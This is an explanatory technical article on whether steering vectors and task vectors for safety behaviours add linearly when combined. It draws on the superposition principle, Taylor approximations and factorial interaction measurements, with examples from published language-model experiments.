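# Whether Steering Vectors and Task Vectors Add Linearly, and What Follows for Combining Safety Edits

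## Steering vectors, task vectors and the question of adding their effects

Steering vectors and task vectors are two ways of editing a trained language model to change its behaviour. An engineer adds a steering vector to the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes as it runs, and a task vector to its weights, the parameters set by training. Because each vector is a list of numbers, an engineer can add two of the same kind, such as one for honesty and one for refusing harmful requests, and apply the sum. However, the model's behaviour may not change by the sum of the two separate effects. How closely it does so matters to anyone who has tested the edits separately and wants to use them together.

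### How a transformer predicts the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. That vector then passes through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feedforward network (an MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an output and adds it on, so that after layer ℓ the vector is

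h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (attention output) + (MLP output).

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model from OpenAI, it holds 1,600 numbers per token.

The network is less linear than all this addition suggests. The final vector is the sum of everything the blocks have written, but, as the note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out, each block computes its output as a non-linear function of the vector it receives. If an engineer adds a vector v at layer 10, the blocks from layer 11 onwards receive a different input and compute different outputs, so the final vector changes by v plus the changes in those outputs.

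After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits z into probabilities: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Raising one token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7. The model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A behaviour such as refusing a request emerges over many of these rounds, so many steps of computation separate it from either kind of edit.

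Developers first set the weights by pre-training on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts the same weights by training on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose, such as answering politely or classifying reviews.

### Making a steering vector

The simplest way to make a steering vector needs only two prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate" separately, recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. They then scaled the difference and added it to the model's activations while it continued the prompt "I hate you because". The unedited model produced an insult, and the steered model produced a declaration of love.

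A single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector, since the two differ in many ways besides the intended one. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs instead. Each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question with two different answer letters appended, one matching the behaviour of interest and one matching its opposite. They recorded the residual stream at the answer letter, took the difference within each pair, and averaged:

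v = mean(activations with the matching answer) − mean(activations with the opposite answer).

The question is identical within a pair, so most of its content cancels, and what remains should mainly reflect the behaviour. To apply the vector, they replaced h with h + αv at one layer, for every token after the user's prompt, where α is the steering strength. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) reports that the behaviour does not appear when α is too small, and that the model's output degrades beyond repair when it is too large.

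For example, Panickssery and colleagues built a steering vector for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and applied it at layer 13 of Meta's Llama 2 7B. When a user suggested eating only dessert at every meal and asked for an opinion, the model called this a great idea at α = 2, but at α = −2 it declined to recommend the diet and mentioned sugar and fat. The vector doesn't change the model's weights, so removing it restores the original model.

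They also measured the effect of such vectors on held-out multiple-choice questions. One behavior they tested was corrigibility, which here means a willingness to let developers change the model. The 13-billion-parameter version gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 when unedited and 0.83 with the vector added at strength 1. The effect of the edit on that measure is the difference, 0.26. An effect in this sense is always specific to a particular edit, measure and set of prompts.

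### Making a task vector

A task vector requires a round of fine-tuning. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define it as the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before, taken number by number:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ₀.

The edited model has weights θ₀ + ατ. With α = 1, this is the fine-tuned model. A negative α moves the weights the opposite way, which gives a method for removing an unwanted behaviour by fine-tuning the model to produce it and then subtracting the resulting τ from θ₀.

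Ilharco and colleagues used a task vector to make GPT-2 Large less toxic. They fine-tuned the model on internet comments rated highly toxic, after which a classifier marked 57% of its outputs as toxic. They then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original weights. The share of toxic outputs fell from the original model's 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on encyclopedia text, a measure of how badly a model predicts it, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Adding a random vector of the same size changed neither figure, so the result depended on the vector's direction and not just on changing the weights.

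A task vector applied alone at α = 1 is guaranteed to produce a model that someone has already trained and can test. Adding two task vectors gives the weights θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂, which neither fine-tuning run reached, so the only way to learn how the resulting model behaves is to measure it.

### Why summing looked natural

According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent concepts as directions in activation space, with a concept's strength corresponding to the distance along its direction. If an activation vector is a sum of these directions, adding the directions for honesty and caution should insert both concepts at once.

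The idea comes from word embeddings, the vectors that earlier language models assigned to words. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as though one could change the gender of any noun by adding a fixed vector. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the idea its current form in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In their notation, features with strengths x₁ and x₂ and directions W₁ and W₂ together produce the activation x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses an even simpler formula, in which the hidden state is the sum of its concept vectors.

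Researchers have not settled how far the hypothesis holds. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as some language models' circular arrangement of the days of the week. The weak version has a good deal of support, but evidence about one concept in one model does not carry over to other concepts or models. Results for word arithmetic were also uneven. One well-known set of embeddings solved 75% of the analogies in an early test but under 30% in a larger one. Lee and colleagues also find that, in a large share of the literature, researchers simply assume the hypothesis to justify linear tools such as steering.

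Even if every concept were a clean direction, the linear representation hypothesis would not establish that the effects of combined edits add. Elhage and colleagues state explicitly that only the map from features to activations is linear. The hypothesis describes what is stored at a given layer and does not predict what later layers compute from it. It also does not cover task vectors, which are in weight space, and the case for adding those has always rested on experiments.

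### What "adding" can mean

Papers on combined edits use words such as "linear" and "compositional" for claims of very different strength. It helps to separate three of them.

- **The vectors can be summed.** This is always true of two vectors of the same length. It is a fact about arithmetic and implies nothing about behaviour.
- **The summed edit produces both behaviours.** This is a practical success, which a developer can check by testing the combined model for each behaviour.
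- **The effects add.** The change that the combined edit causes, relative to the unedited model, equals the sum of the changes that each edit causes alone. This property is additivity, and the shortfall or excess is the interaction term.

*Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (Perin, Boscaini and colleagues, 2026) provides a case in which all three can be told apart. Its method converts a steering vector into a change of weights without any fine-tuning. The paper proves that a weighted sum of two such weight changes equals the weight change built from the same weighted sum of the two steering vectors, a property it calls linearity. This holds exactly only if both conversions use the same average input, and in practice the inputs differ slightly. The result concerns only the vectors and how edits are constructed from them.

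They also tested combinations of edits. They prompted Llama 3.1 8B to behave badly and had another language model score the answers from 0 to 100. The unedited model scored 92.1 for sycophancy. An edit against sycophancy lowered this to 14.6, and an edit against hallucination, applied alone, lowered it to 50.6. With both edits the score was 2.3, and hallucination was almost gone as well. The separate reductions sum to about 119 points, but the combined reduction was 89.8. The effects could not have added on this scale, because the score would have fallen below zero. This doesn't matter to a developer who only wants less sycophancy, but adding the separate reductions would have predicted the combined score poorly.

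Steering effects can also add linearly without producing the desired result. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) identifies summing separately extracted vectors as a core assumption of multi-attribute steering and shows why it can disappoint. In one model, the vectors for a concise tone and an expert tone had a cosine similarity of −0.45, so they point partly in opposite directions and weaken each other when summed. This may well spoil the result for someone who wants both tones, but the effects could still be additive. If the concise vector alone makes answers less expert, adding the effects would predict a weaker expert tone in the combination.

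### Two meanings of superposition

The rule at issue is usually called the superposition principle. In a linear system, the response to several inputs together is the sum of the responses to each input alone. Engineers use it to calculate how far a beam bends under two loads by adding the bending that each load would cause on its own.

Interpretability researchers use "superposition" differently. Following Elhage and colleagues, they say a network exhibits superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When each feature was active only rarely, the network kept all five and spread their directions out like the points of a pentagon. A space has room for only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so, as the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*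 (2026) notes, some of the features' directions must overlap.

Overlap between edits causes side effects, but the edits' effects can still add linearly. Suppose a purely linear readout measures refusal, one unit of a refusal vector raises the reading by 1, and one unit of an honesty vector raises it by 0.3 because the two directions overlap. Applying both raises the reading by 1.3, so the superposition principle holds exactly even though the honesty edit affects refusal. Additivity can fail only if there is a non-linear step between the edit and the measurement, and transformers have many such steps.

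### Safety edits tested alone

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) observes that most steering studies apply one vector at a time. A developer, however, may well want a model that is both helpful and trustworthy. Some researchers have begun to combine goals. *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (2025), for example, steers with separate vectors for truthfulness, toxicity and bias. According to *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026), some earlier studies that simply summed vectors found destructive interference, while others found mild success. In its own experiments, summing worked reliably once each vector had the right layer and strength.

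A developer might have three edits, one that strengthens refusal of harmful requests, one for honesty and one that lowers toxicity. Each has passed its own tests, including a check that it leaves the model's general abilities intact. If the effects add, the developer can use those results to predict how a model with all three edits will perform, but otherwise the combined model is new and untested.

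Measurements by Perin and colleagues suggest how far the effect of combined edits can be from the sum of their separate effects. Unedited, Llama 3.1 8B solved 77.1% of a set of school mathematics problems. Steering vectors against evil, hallucination and sycophancy, applied one at a time, left its score between 74.9% and 77.3%. Adding the three changes predicts a score of 74.2% with all three vectors applied, but the model scored 55.0%. Ordinary task vectors for the same traits did worse, with a predicted score of 74.0% and a measured score of 32.9%. But with the weight edits that Perin and colleagues built from steering vectors, the predicted score was 78.1% and the measured score was 79.2%.

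## The superposition principle and the methods that depend on it

Anyone who predicts the joint effect of several edits by adding their separate effects is using the superposition principle. Daniel Bernoulli stated a version of it for vibrating bodies in 1753, and his contemporary Leonhard Euler rejected it. It later became one of the most useful tools in physics and engineering because it lets people solve a complicated problem by solving its simple parts. The principle holds exactly only for linear systems, so a developer cannot break the problem down this way when the effects of edits do not add.

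### Additivity and homogeneity

A system takes an input x and produces an output f(x). It is linear if, for all inputs x and y and all numbers α and β,

f(αx + βy) = αf(x) + βf(y).

A linear algebra textbook from Stanford warns that this is easy to misread as a mere rearrangement of brackets. On the left, someone combines two inputs and runs the system once. On the right, they run the system twice, on each input alone, and combine the outputs. The equation bundles together two conditions:

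- Additivity: f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y).
- Homogeneity: f(αx) = αf(x).

Additivity and homogeneity overlap. *Linear Systems and Review*, in The Feynman Lectures on Physics, points out that putting x + x into the additivity equation gives the α = 2 case of homogeneity. Let F(v) be the change that an edit v causes in a model. If F(2v) ≠ 2F(v), then F(v + v) ≠ F(v) + F(v), so additivity fails. A developer can therefore disprove additivity by testing one edit at two strengths, v and 2v.

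The same reasoning applies to fractional and negative strengths. Two half-strength copies of v make one full copy, so under additivity half the strength must produce half the effect. Adding v to −v leaves the model unedited, so reversing an edit must exactly reverse its effect, giving F(−v) = −F(v). Continuing in this way gives homogeneity for every fraction. Extending it to all real numbers also requires F to be continuous. According to *On Functions Whose Graph Is a Hamel Basis*, Augustin-Louis Cauchy proved that the only continuous additive functions of a real number are the linear ones, and Georg Hamel constructed a discontinuous exception in 1905. The logits of an ordinary transformer vary continuously with its activations and weights, so if the effects of edits on logits were always additive, they would be homogeneous too.

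The converse is false, and this matters more in practice. Smits, in *Linear Transformations*, gives a function of two numbers that is homogeneous but not additive:

φ(x, y) = (x³ + y³)^(1/3).

Multiplying both x and y by a also multiplies φ(x, y) = ∛(x³ + y³) by a, because the sum of cubes is multiplied by a³. But φ(1, 0) and φ(0, 1) are both 1, while φ(1, 1) is the cube root of 2, about 1.26. If x and y were the strengths of two edits, each edit and any fixed mixture of them would pass every scaling test. Yet at equal strengths, their joint effect would be 37% less than the sum of their separate effects.

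Testing one pair isn't enough to establish additivity either. McCuan (2022), in *Russell Newton's Homogeneous Function*, examines the same function and finds pairs that happen to add correctly. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, −1) give 1 and −1, and together they give φ(1, −1) = 0, as additivity predicts. But if the second input is doubled, the separate outputs are 1 and −2, which sum to −1, while the joint output is the cube root of −7, about −1.91. McCuan shows that −1 is the only non-zero value of y for which (0, y) adds correctly to (1, 0), so a test at that strength alone would wrongly suggest that the inputs also add at other strengths.

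Additivity without homogeneity is rarer. Hamel's function is one example, and Smits gives a simpler one, complex conjugation, which turns the complex number a + bi into a − bi (where i² = −1). Conjugation is additive because conjugating two numbers and then adding them gives the same result as adding them first. However, it fails homogeneity when the scaling factor is i. Multiplying i by i gives −1, which conjugation leaves unchanged, but conjugating i first gives −i, and multiplying that by i gives +1. Steering strengths are real numbers, so this failure can't occur when an engineer scales an edit, though complex factors are important in signal analysis.

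### Measuring from a baseline

The equation y = 2x + 1 fails both conditions, although its graph is a straight line and many people would call it linear. Inputs of 1 and 2 give outputs of 3 and 5, which sum to 8, but an input of 3 gives 7. Doubling the input from 1 to 2 raises the output from 3 to 5 instead of 6. The constant 1 causes both failures because every output includes it, so adding two outputs counts it twice. After subtracting it, inputs of 1, 2 and 3 give 2, 4 and 6, and both conditions hold.

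Such a function is affine, meaning linear plus a constant. eCampusOntario's *Linear Functions* states that f is affine exactly when f(x) − f(0) is linear.

For a model, f(0) is the unedited model's behaviour, which is seldom zero. In the mathematics test that Perin and colleagues ran on Llama 3.1 8B, adding the raw scores for the three steering vectors would predict a combined score of more than 220%. Researchers who study whether edits add therefore have to work with changes from the unedited model. With no edit, the change is zero by definition, so any remaining failure of additivity must have another cause.

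A function can violate superposition for many reasons besides a constant offset. The Stanford textbook uses the maximum of a list of numbers as an example. The lists (1, −1) and (−1, 1) each have a maximum of 1, but their average, (0, 0), has a maximum of 0. An affine function would give 1, because its output for the average of two inputs is always the average of their outputs. Subtracting a baseline therefore can't make the maximum linear.

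Whether the effects of two edits add can depend on how developers score the model. If the effects add on every prompt, they also add in the average score, because averaging is linear. They need not add in the worst score, because the worst prompt for the combined model may differ from the worst prompt for either edit alone.

### Predicting combinations from single tests

Linearity lets a few tests stand in for a great many. Suppose a system has n inputs and is linear. An engineer sets the first input to 1 and the others to 0, records the output c₁, and does the same for each of the others. Any input is a weighted sum of these n test inputs, so its output must be

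f(x) = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ.

If the system is affine, the engineer needs one more test, with every input at zero, to find the baseline.

The Stanford textbook illustrates this with a bridge that can carry weights at three places. In its made-up but realistic figures, one ton at each place in turn makes a certain point on the bridge sag by 0.12, 0.31 and 0.26 millimetres. For loads of 0.5, 1.1 and 0.3 tons together, the predicted sag is

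0.5 × 0.12 + 1.1 × 0.31 + 0.3 × 0.26 = 0.479 mm,

and the measured sag is 0.481. A heavier set of loads gives a prediction of 0.740 and a measurement of 0.736. The last two measurements serve as a check on linearity, which the three single-load tests could not provide. The textbook also limits the claim to weights that the bridge is designed to handle.

The number of tests saved grows quickly with the number of inputs. Ten edits that are each either on or off can be combined in 1,024 ways, including the unedited model. If their effects add, ten tests and a baseline measurement are enough to predict the results of all of these, and of combinations at intermediate strengths. Each combination of interest has to be measured if the effects may interact in arbitrary ways.

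Even under perfect additivity, parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together. An exercise in the same textbook concerns a device with three processors, whose temperature is an affine function of the power each one uses. With all three idling at a power of 10, the temperature is 30. Running one processor at full power, 100, while the others idle raises the temperature to 60, 70 or 65, depending on the processor, which is below the exercise's limit of 85. But running all three at full power would add the separate increases of 30, 40 and 35, giving a temperature of 135. Because the increases add, the engineer can predict this overheating from the single tests and work out that all three processors can safely run together at a power of up to about 57.

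### Green's functions

A load can also be spread continuously, like snow along a cable. An engineer can't test each of its infinitely many points of application, but Green's functions extend the method to this case.

The problem has the form

Lu = f,

where f(x) is the load at point x, u(x) is the unknown response, and L is a linear operator. An operator turns one function into another, for example by differentiating it twice. Differentiation is additive and homogeneous, since the slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes, so any weighted sum of derivatives is a linear operator. The lecture notes *Fourier Analysis* give the example of a damped oscillator, such as a weight on a spring with friction.

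Engineering course notes from FAMU-FSU describe how to cut the load into narrow spikes. A slice of width Δs around the point s carries a total load of f(s)Δs. If the slice is thin enough, it acts like a load concentrated at s, which mathematicians write as f(s)Δs · δ(x − s). The symbol δ is the delta function, an infinitely narrow spike with a total of 1. The whole load is approximately the sum of its slices:

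f(x) ≈ Σ f(s)Δs · δ(x − s).

Let G(x, s) be the response at x to a load of 1 concentrated at s. This is the Green's function. By homogeneity, the slice at s, with its load of f(s)Δs, produces a response of G(x, s)f(s)Δs. By additivity, the response to the whole load is the sum of these. As the slices become thinner, the sum turns into an integral:

u(x) = ∫ G(x, s) f(s) ds.

We can check the result by applying L to both sides. L acts only on x, so it can move inside the integral over s, where LG(x, s) = δ(x − s). Integrating f(s) against this delta function gives f(x), so Lu = f.

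MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 14* (2014) introduces Green's functions by analogy with the inverse of a matrix. With finitely many inputs, the equation is Au = f for some matrix A, and each column of A⁻¹ is the response to a load of 1 on a single input. Multiplying A⁻¹ by f adds up those columns, each weighted by its load in f. With a continuous range of inputs, the integral replaces this sum.

A stretched string makes a good example. UBC's *Introduction to Green's functions* (2012) considers a string under a tension of 1, fixed at height zero at x = 0 and x = 1, with a force distributed along it. If u measures deflection in the direction of the force, the equation is

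−u″ = f, with u(0) = u(1) = 0.

Suppose a single load of 1 acts at the point s. Everywhere else u″ = 0, so the string consists of two straight pieces that meet at s. The load makes the slope drop by 1 there. If the slope is a on the left, it is a − 1 on the right, and the string has to return to zero at the far end:

as + (a − 1)(1 − s) = 0, which gives a = 1 − s.

The Green's function is therefore

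G(x, s) = x(1 − s) when x ≤ s, and s(1 − x) when x > s.

This agrees with the formula for a string of any length in *Notes on the 1d-Laplacian Green's function* (Johnson, 2011). A unit load at 0.25 deflects the midpoint by 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. A unit load at the midpoint deflects it by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With both loads on the string, superposition predicts a midpoint deflection of 0.375.

Solving the two-load problem from scratch confirms this. The string has three straight pieces, with slopes a, a − 1 and a − 2. Its height must return to zero at the far end, so 0.25a + 0.25(a − 1) + 0.5(a − 2) = 0, which gives a = 1.25. The height is therefore 0.25 × 1.25 = 0.3125 at the first load and 0.3125 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.375 at the midpoint.

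The formula also applies to continuous loads. For a force of 1 per unit length along the whole string, the deflection of the midpoint is the area under G(0.5, s). That area is a triangle with base 1 and height 0.25, so the deflection is 0.125.

The fixed ends matter for the same reason the baseline did in y = 2x + 1. Raising one end of the string to a height of 1 would put the midpoint at 0.5 with no load. Adding the heights measured in two single-load tests would then count that 0.5 twice, whereas adding the changes from the unloaded string would still give the right answer.

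### Splitting a signal into sinusoids

One way to analyze an input signal that varies over time is to treat it as a rapid series of hammer blows, as The Feynman Lectures on Physics suggest, and use a Green's function. The other main way is to split it into sine and cosine waves, called sinusoids. This is Fourier analysis, named after Joseph Fourier, whose work did much to win acceptance for Bernoulli's superposition principle.

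It works for systems that are both linear and time-invariant. Time-invariance means that delaying the input delays the output by the same amount and changes nothing else. Such a system can change a sinusoid's size and phase (the timing of its peaks), but never its frequency.

The proof is short if one uses the complex exponential e^(iωt) = cos ωt + i sin ωt, which bundles a cosine and a sine of the same frequency. Let y(t) be the system's output for this input, and delay the input by a time τ. By time-invariance, the output becomes y(t − τ). But the delayed input is also just the original input multiplied by a constant:

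e^(iω(t − τ)) = e^(−iωτ) · e^(iωt).

By homogeneity, the output must be multiplied by the same constant. Hence

y(t − τ) = e^(−iωτ) y(t).

Setting t = τ gives y(τ) = y(0) e^(iωτ). This holds for every τ, so the output is the original exponential multiplied by a single complex number, y(0), usually written H(ω). The system scales the wave's amplitude by the magnitude of H(ω) and shifts its phase by the angle of H(ω).

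This argument requires homogeneity for complex factors. Complex conjugation, for example, is additive and time-invariant, but it turns e^(iωt) into e^(−iωt), which has a different frequency. For a physical system that takes real signals, we can get this homogeneity by processing the real and imaginary parts separately and recombining them.

Practically every curve is a sum of sinusoids, perhaps infinitely many. An engineer can therefore split a signal into sinusoids, multiply each one by the system's H(ω) at that frequency, and add the results. The catalogue of single responses here is the function H, which the engineer can measure by playing one pure tone at a time.

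Radios rely on superposition. The Feynman Lectures on Physics gives the example of two equally strong stations broadcasting at 780 and 550 kilocycles per second. The antenna receives both signals. The first part of the radio is a linear circuit, so neither signal changes the circuit's response to the other, and the total response is the sum of the two. When someone tunes the radio to 780, the circuit responds very strongly to that frequency and only weakly to 550, so only the first station is audible.

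The combined output of a linear system can look quite unlike the separate outputs that add up to it. Errede, in *Theory of Distortion II*, plots the sum of two equal tones at 1,000 and 950 hertz (cycles per second). The tones drift in and out of step, so their sum swells and fades 50 times a second, and at some moments they cancel completely. Neither tone swells or fades alone, but the output at every instant is still the sum of the two, as the superposition principle requires.

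### New frequencies from a non-linear system

Errede then adds a small quadratic term to the system. For an input S, the output is now

R = K(S + εS²),

where K is the amplification and ε sets the strength of the non-linearity. Take an input of two tones, S = A cos ω₁t + B cos ω₂t. Squaring it gives

S² = A² cos² ω₁t + B² cos² ω₂t + 2AB cos ω₁t cos ω₂t.

Two standard identities turn the products into ordinary cosines: cos² θ = ½(1 + cos 2θ), and cos θ cos φ = ½[cos(θ − φ) + cos(θ + φ)]. The result is

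S² = ½A² + ½B² + ½A² cos 2ω₁t + ½B² cos 2ω₂t + AB cos(ω₁ − ω₂)t + AB cos(ω₁ + ω₂)t.

The first four terms also appear when an engineer tests the tones one at a time, because each tone by itself produces a constant offset and a second harmonic, a wave at twice its own frequency. The last two terms appear only when both tones are present, because their size is the product AB. Their frequencies are the difference and the sum of the original frequencies. Engineers call this intermodulation distortion, and these two terms correspond to the interaction term when edits are combined.

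According to lecture slides from the University of Illinois, for example, a person who hears loud tones of 300 and 400 hertz together also hears faint tones at 100 and 700 hertz, which arise only from the non-linear response of the ear and brain. Guitarists deliberately use the same effect. *Distorted Sounds* (2025) uses the same kind of identities to show how a distorting amplifier generates notes that the musician did not play.

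These new tones can be larger than any distortion in the separate tests. In Errede's illustrations, A, B and K are all 1 and ε is 0.25, a deliberately large value. Each tone by itself produces a second harmonic of size 0.125. The sum and difference tones are each twice that size, 0.25.

An engineer can at least tell from the harmonics that the system isn't linear, and one who knew that it had exactly this quadratic form could calculate ε from them and predict the intermodulation. Other systems show no sign of nonlinearity when each input is tested alone. One example is the product x₁x₂, which Boyd and Lall include in *Linear functions* among functions for students to classify. The output is zero whenever either input is zero, so such tests would suggest that neither input has any effect.

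With a cubic term in place of the quadratic one, so that R = K(S + εS³), each tone also alters the system's response to the other. Errede's formula for the size of the output at the first tone's own frequency is

KA[1 + (3/2)ε(½A² + B²)].

With A = K = 1 and ε = −0.25, the output at this frequency is about 0.81 when the first tone plays alone and about 0.44 when a second tone of equal amplitude plays with it. Someone who had thoroughly tested the first tone alone at the same amplitude would overestimate its contribution to the combination by almost a factor of two.

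A new frequency in the output proves that a system is non-linear only if the system is time-invariant. A device that multiplies its input by a wave it generates is linear, because it multiplies every part of the input by the same wave, but it still shifts frequencies.

### Small changes

Most real systems are not exactly linear, and the superposition principle is useful anyway because many of them are close to linear for small changes. Calculus explains why. If f is smooth, its graph looks straight when one zooms in far enough on any point. Near a point z, the first-order Taylor approximation is

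f(x) ≈ f(z) + ∇f(z) · (x − z),

where the gradient ∇f(z) lists how fast the output changes with each input. This is an affine function of x. After subtracting the baseline f(z), the change in the output is approximately a linear function of the change in the input, and the superposition principle approximately applies to changes. Researchers have applied the same approximation to whole neural networks, around their pre-trained weights, to study task vectors.

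A pendulum is the standard example of a system that is approximately linear only for small displacements. The force that pulls it back is proportional to sin θ, where θ is its angle from the vertical, and for small angles sin θ is almost equal to θ. At 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, the sine is 0.199, so treating the force as linear causes an error of less than 1%. Five such displacements add up to 1 radian, where the sine is 0.841, but the sum of their five separate sines is 0.993. Similarly, combining many edits can take a model outside the range where a linear approximation is accurate, even if each edit is mild on its own.

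No fixed size counts as small for every system. One thing that matters is how strongly the function curves compared with its slope. Reed College's *Nonlinear Oscillators* writes the force on an oscillating particle as

F = −kx − u₂x² − u₃x³ − …

The first term describes an ideal spring, and the rest become significant only at larger amplitudes. The quadratic term is a fraction u₂x/k of the linear one, so x counts as small when it is much less than k/u₂. Halving x quarters the quadratic term but only halves the linear one, so the linear approximation improves as changes shrink. Similarly, in Errede's quadratic system, halving the loudness of both tones cuts the sum and difference tones to a quarter.

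The error of a linear approximation can depend more on the direction of the change than on its size. The Stanford textbook approximates the function x₁ + exp(x₂ − x₁) near the point (1, 2) and lists the errors at four nearby points. These errors follow the change in x₂ − x₁ more closely than the distance from (1, 2).

| Point | Distance from (1, 2) | Change in x₂ − x₁ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.96, 1.98) | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.0005 |
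| (1.10, 2.11) | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| (0.85, 2.05) | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.0582 |
| (1.25, 2.41) | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.0367 |

The second and third points are about equally far away, but the error at the third is several hundred times larger. The function curves only when x₂ − x₁ changes, so increasing both inputs by the same amount causes no error, however large the increase. Similarly, two edits of the same length could differ greatly in how far an engineer can scale them before additivity fails.

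The starting point also matters. At x = 0, the function x² has a slope of zero, so its linear approximation predicts no change. But doubling x quadruples the true change, however small x is. The approximation also needs a smooth function, and the maximum isn't smooth where two entries tie. Starting from (0, 0), changes of (h, −h) and (−h, h) each raise the maximum by h for any positive h, but together they leave it at zero.

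Finally, it depends on how much error the user can accept. An error of 0.06 may be harmless in a score from 0 to 100 but serious in the probability that a model will follow a dangerous instruction.

An engineer who steers a language model can't simply shrink the edits until their effects add, because steering that is too weak doesn't produce the intended behaviour. Experiments are needed to find out whether any steering strength is both high enough to produce the behaviour and low enough for the effects to add.

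## How to measure whether two edits add

To measure whether two edits add, an engineer tests a model four times on the same prompts: unedited, with edit a, with edit b, and with both. If f is the score in each test, the interaction term is

I(a, b) = f(a + b) − f(a) − f(b) + f(0).

The formula adds the unedited model's score, f(0), because f(a + b) includes this baseline once, but subtracting f(a) and f(b) removes it twice. If F(x) = f(x) − f(0) is the change from the unedited model, the formula becomes F(a + b) − F(a) − F(b). If the result is zero, the effects add on this measure. If it is positive, the combined model scores higher than expected from the separate tests.

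Statisticians call this a factorial experiment because it covers every combination of settings. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, ran one on GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences like "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a book to", and the score was the logit for "Bob" minus the logit for "Alice". Earlier research had found a primary group of attention heads that promote the right name and a backup group. Removing the primary heads lowered the score by 0.463, and removing the backups lowered it by 0.350. If these effects added, removing both groups would lower the score by 0.813, but it fell by 1.869. Removing the backups therefore lowered the score by 1.406 when the primary heads were already gone, about four times as much as when they were working.

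*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports a similar result for the same kind of task. Removing eleven primary and backup heads together lowered the score by 1.30, while the drops from removing each head alone summed to 0.67. For a random set of the same size, the effects roughly added, so the excess didn't come simply from removing many heads at once.

An interaction is harder to estimate than a single effect because it combines four noisy scores instead of two. Suppose a behaviour appears in about half of 200 responses in each of the four conditions. Each score then has a standard error (a typical sampling error) of about 3.5 percentage points. If the four sampling errors are independent, the standard error of the interaction is about 7 points, so chance could easily produce an apparent interaction of 10 points. Using the same prompts in every condition usually reduces this error, because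 the engineer can calculate the interaction for each prompt and then average, which cancels differences in how hard the prompts are.

With three or more edits, there are several interactions to measure. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, varied the output format, persona and urgency of prompts for 164 programming problems, with three settings of each. For GPT-4o-mini, one combination scored 12.2 points below the baseline plus the three separate effects. They call this gap a three-way interaction, but it could come from any pair of constraints or from all three together. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove a formula that separates these interactions. The effect of changing a set of components is the sum of their single effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or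 more, so three edits have three pair terms and one triple term.

Measuring every term requires testing every combination of edits, so each added on/off edit doubles the number of tests. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes tests of all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons. For ten on/off edits, an engineer could measure only the baseline, the single edits and the pairs, which takes 56 tests instead of 1,024 but would miss any interaction that needs three edits. In GPT-2 small, Erramilli found a triple term of about 0.32 logits among three groups of heads, on top of the pair terms.

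### What happens as edits shrink

When edits are small, calculus gives a simple formula for the interaction. Let a and b be vectors in the same space, such as the residual stream at one layer or the model's weights, and let f be smooth. The second-order Taylor approximation is

f(a) ≈ f(0) + gᵀa + ½aᵀHa,

where g is the gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. H describes how the slope in one direction changes as one moves in another. For both edits together,

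f(a + b) ≈ f(0) + gᵀa + gᵀb + ½aᵀHa + ½bᵀHb + aᵀHb.

The last term comes from ½aᵀHb + ½bᵀHa, which are equal because H is symmetric. Every other term cancels in the interaction formula, leaving

I(a, b) ≈ aᵀHb.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove an exact version for changes of any size. It replaces H with its average over the parallelogram with corners 0, a, b and a + b.

The formula predicts that halving both edits will cut the interaction to a quarter. The separate effects only halve, so the interaction is half as large relative to them. If only one edit shrinks, the interaction shrinks in proportion to it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues saw roughly this pattern when they moved the outputs of six GPT-2 small heads step by step from their normal values to replacement values. The interaction between each head and the rest of the model grew about linearly with the distance moved.

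Large edits need not follow the formula. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) examines two rows of weights in DNABERT-2, a model trained on DNA sequences. Removing one row alone raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by 0.022, and removing the other alone raised it by 0.006. Removing both produced an interaction of 2.01. The small-edit formula predicts that halving both edits would reduce the interaction to a quarter, about 0.50, but when the rows were suppressed by half, it was 0.053. A test at half strength would therefore have given very little warning of the interaction at full strength.

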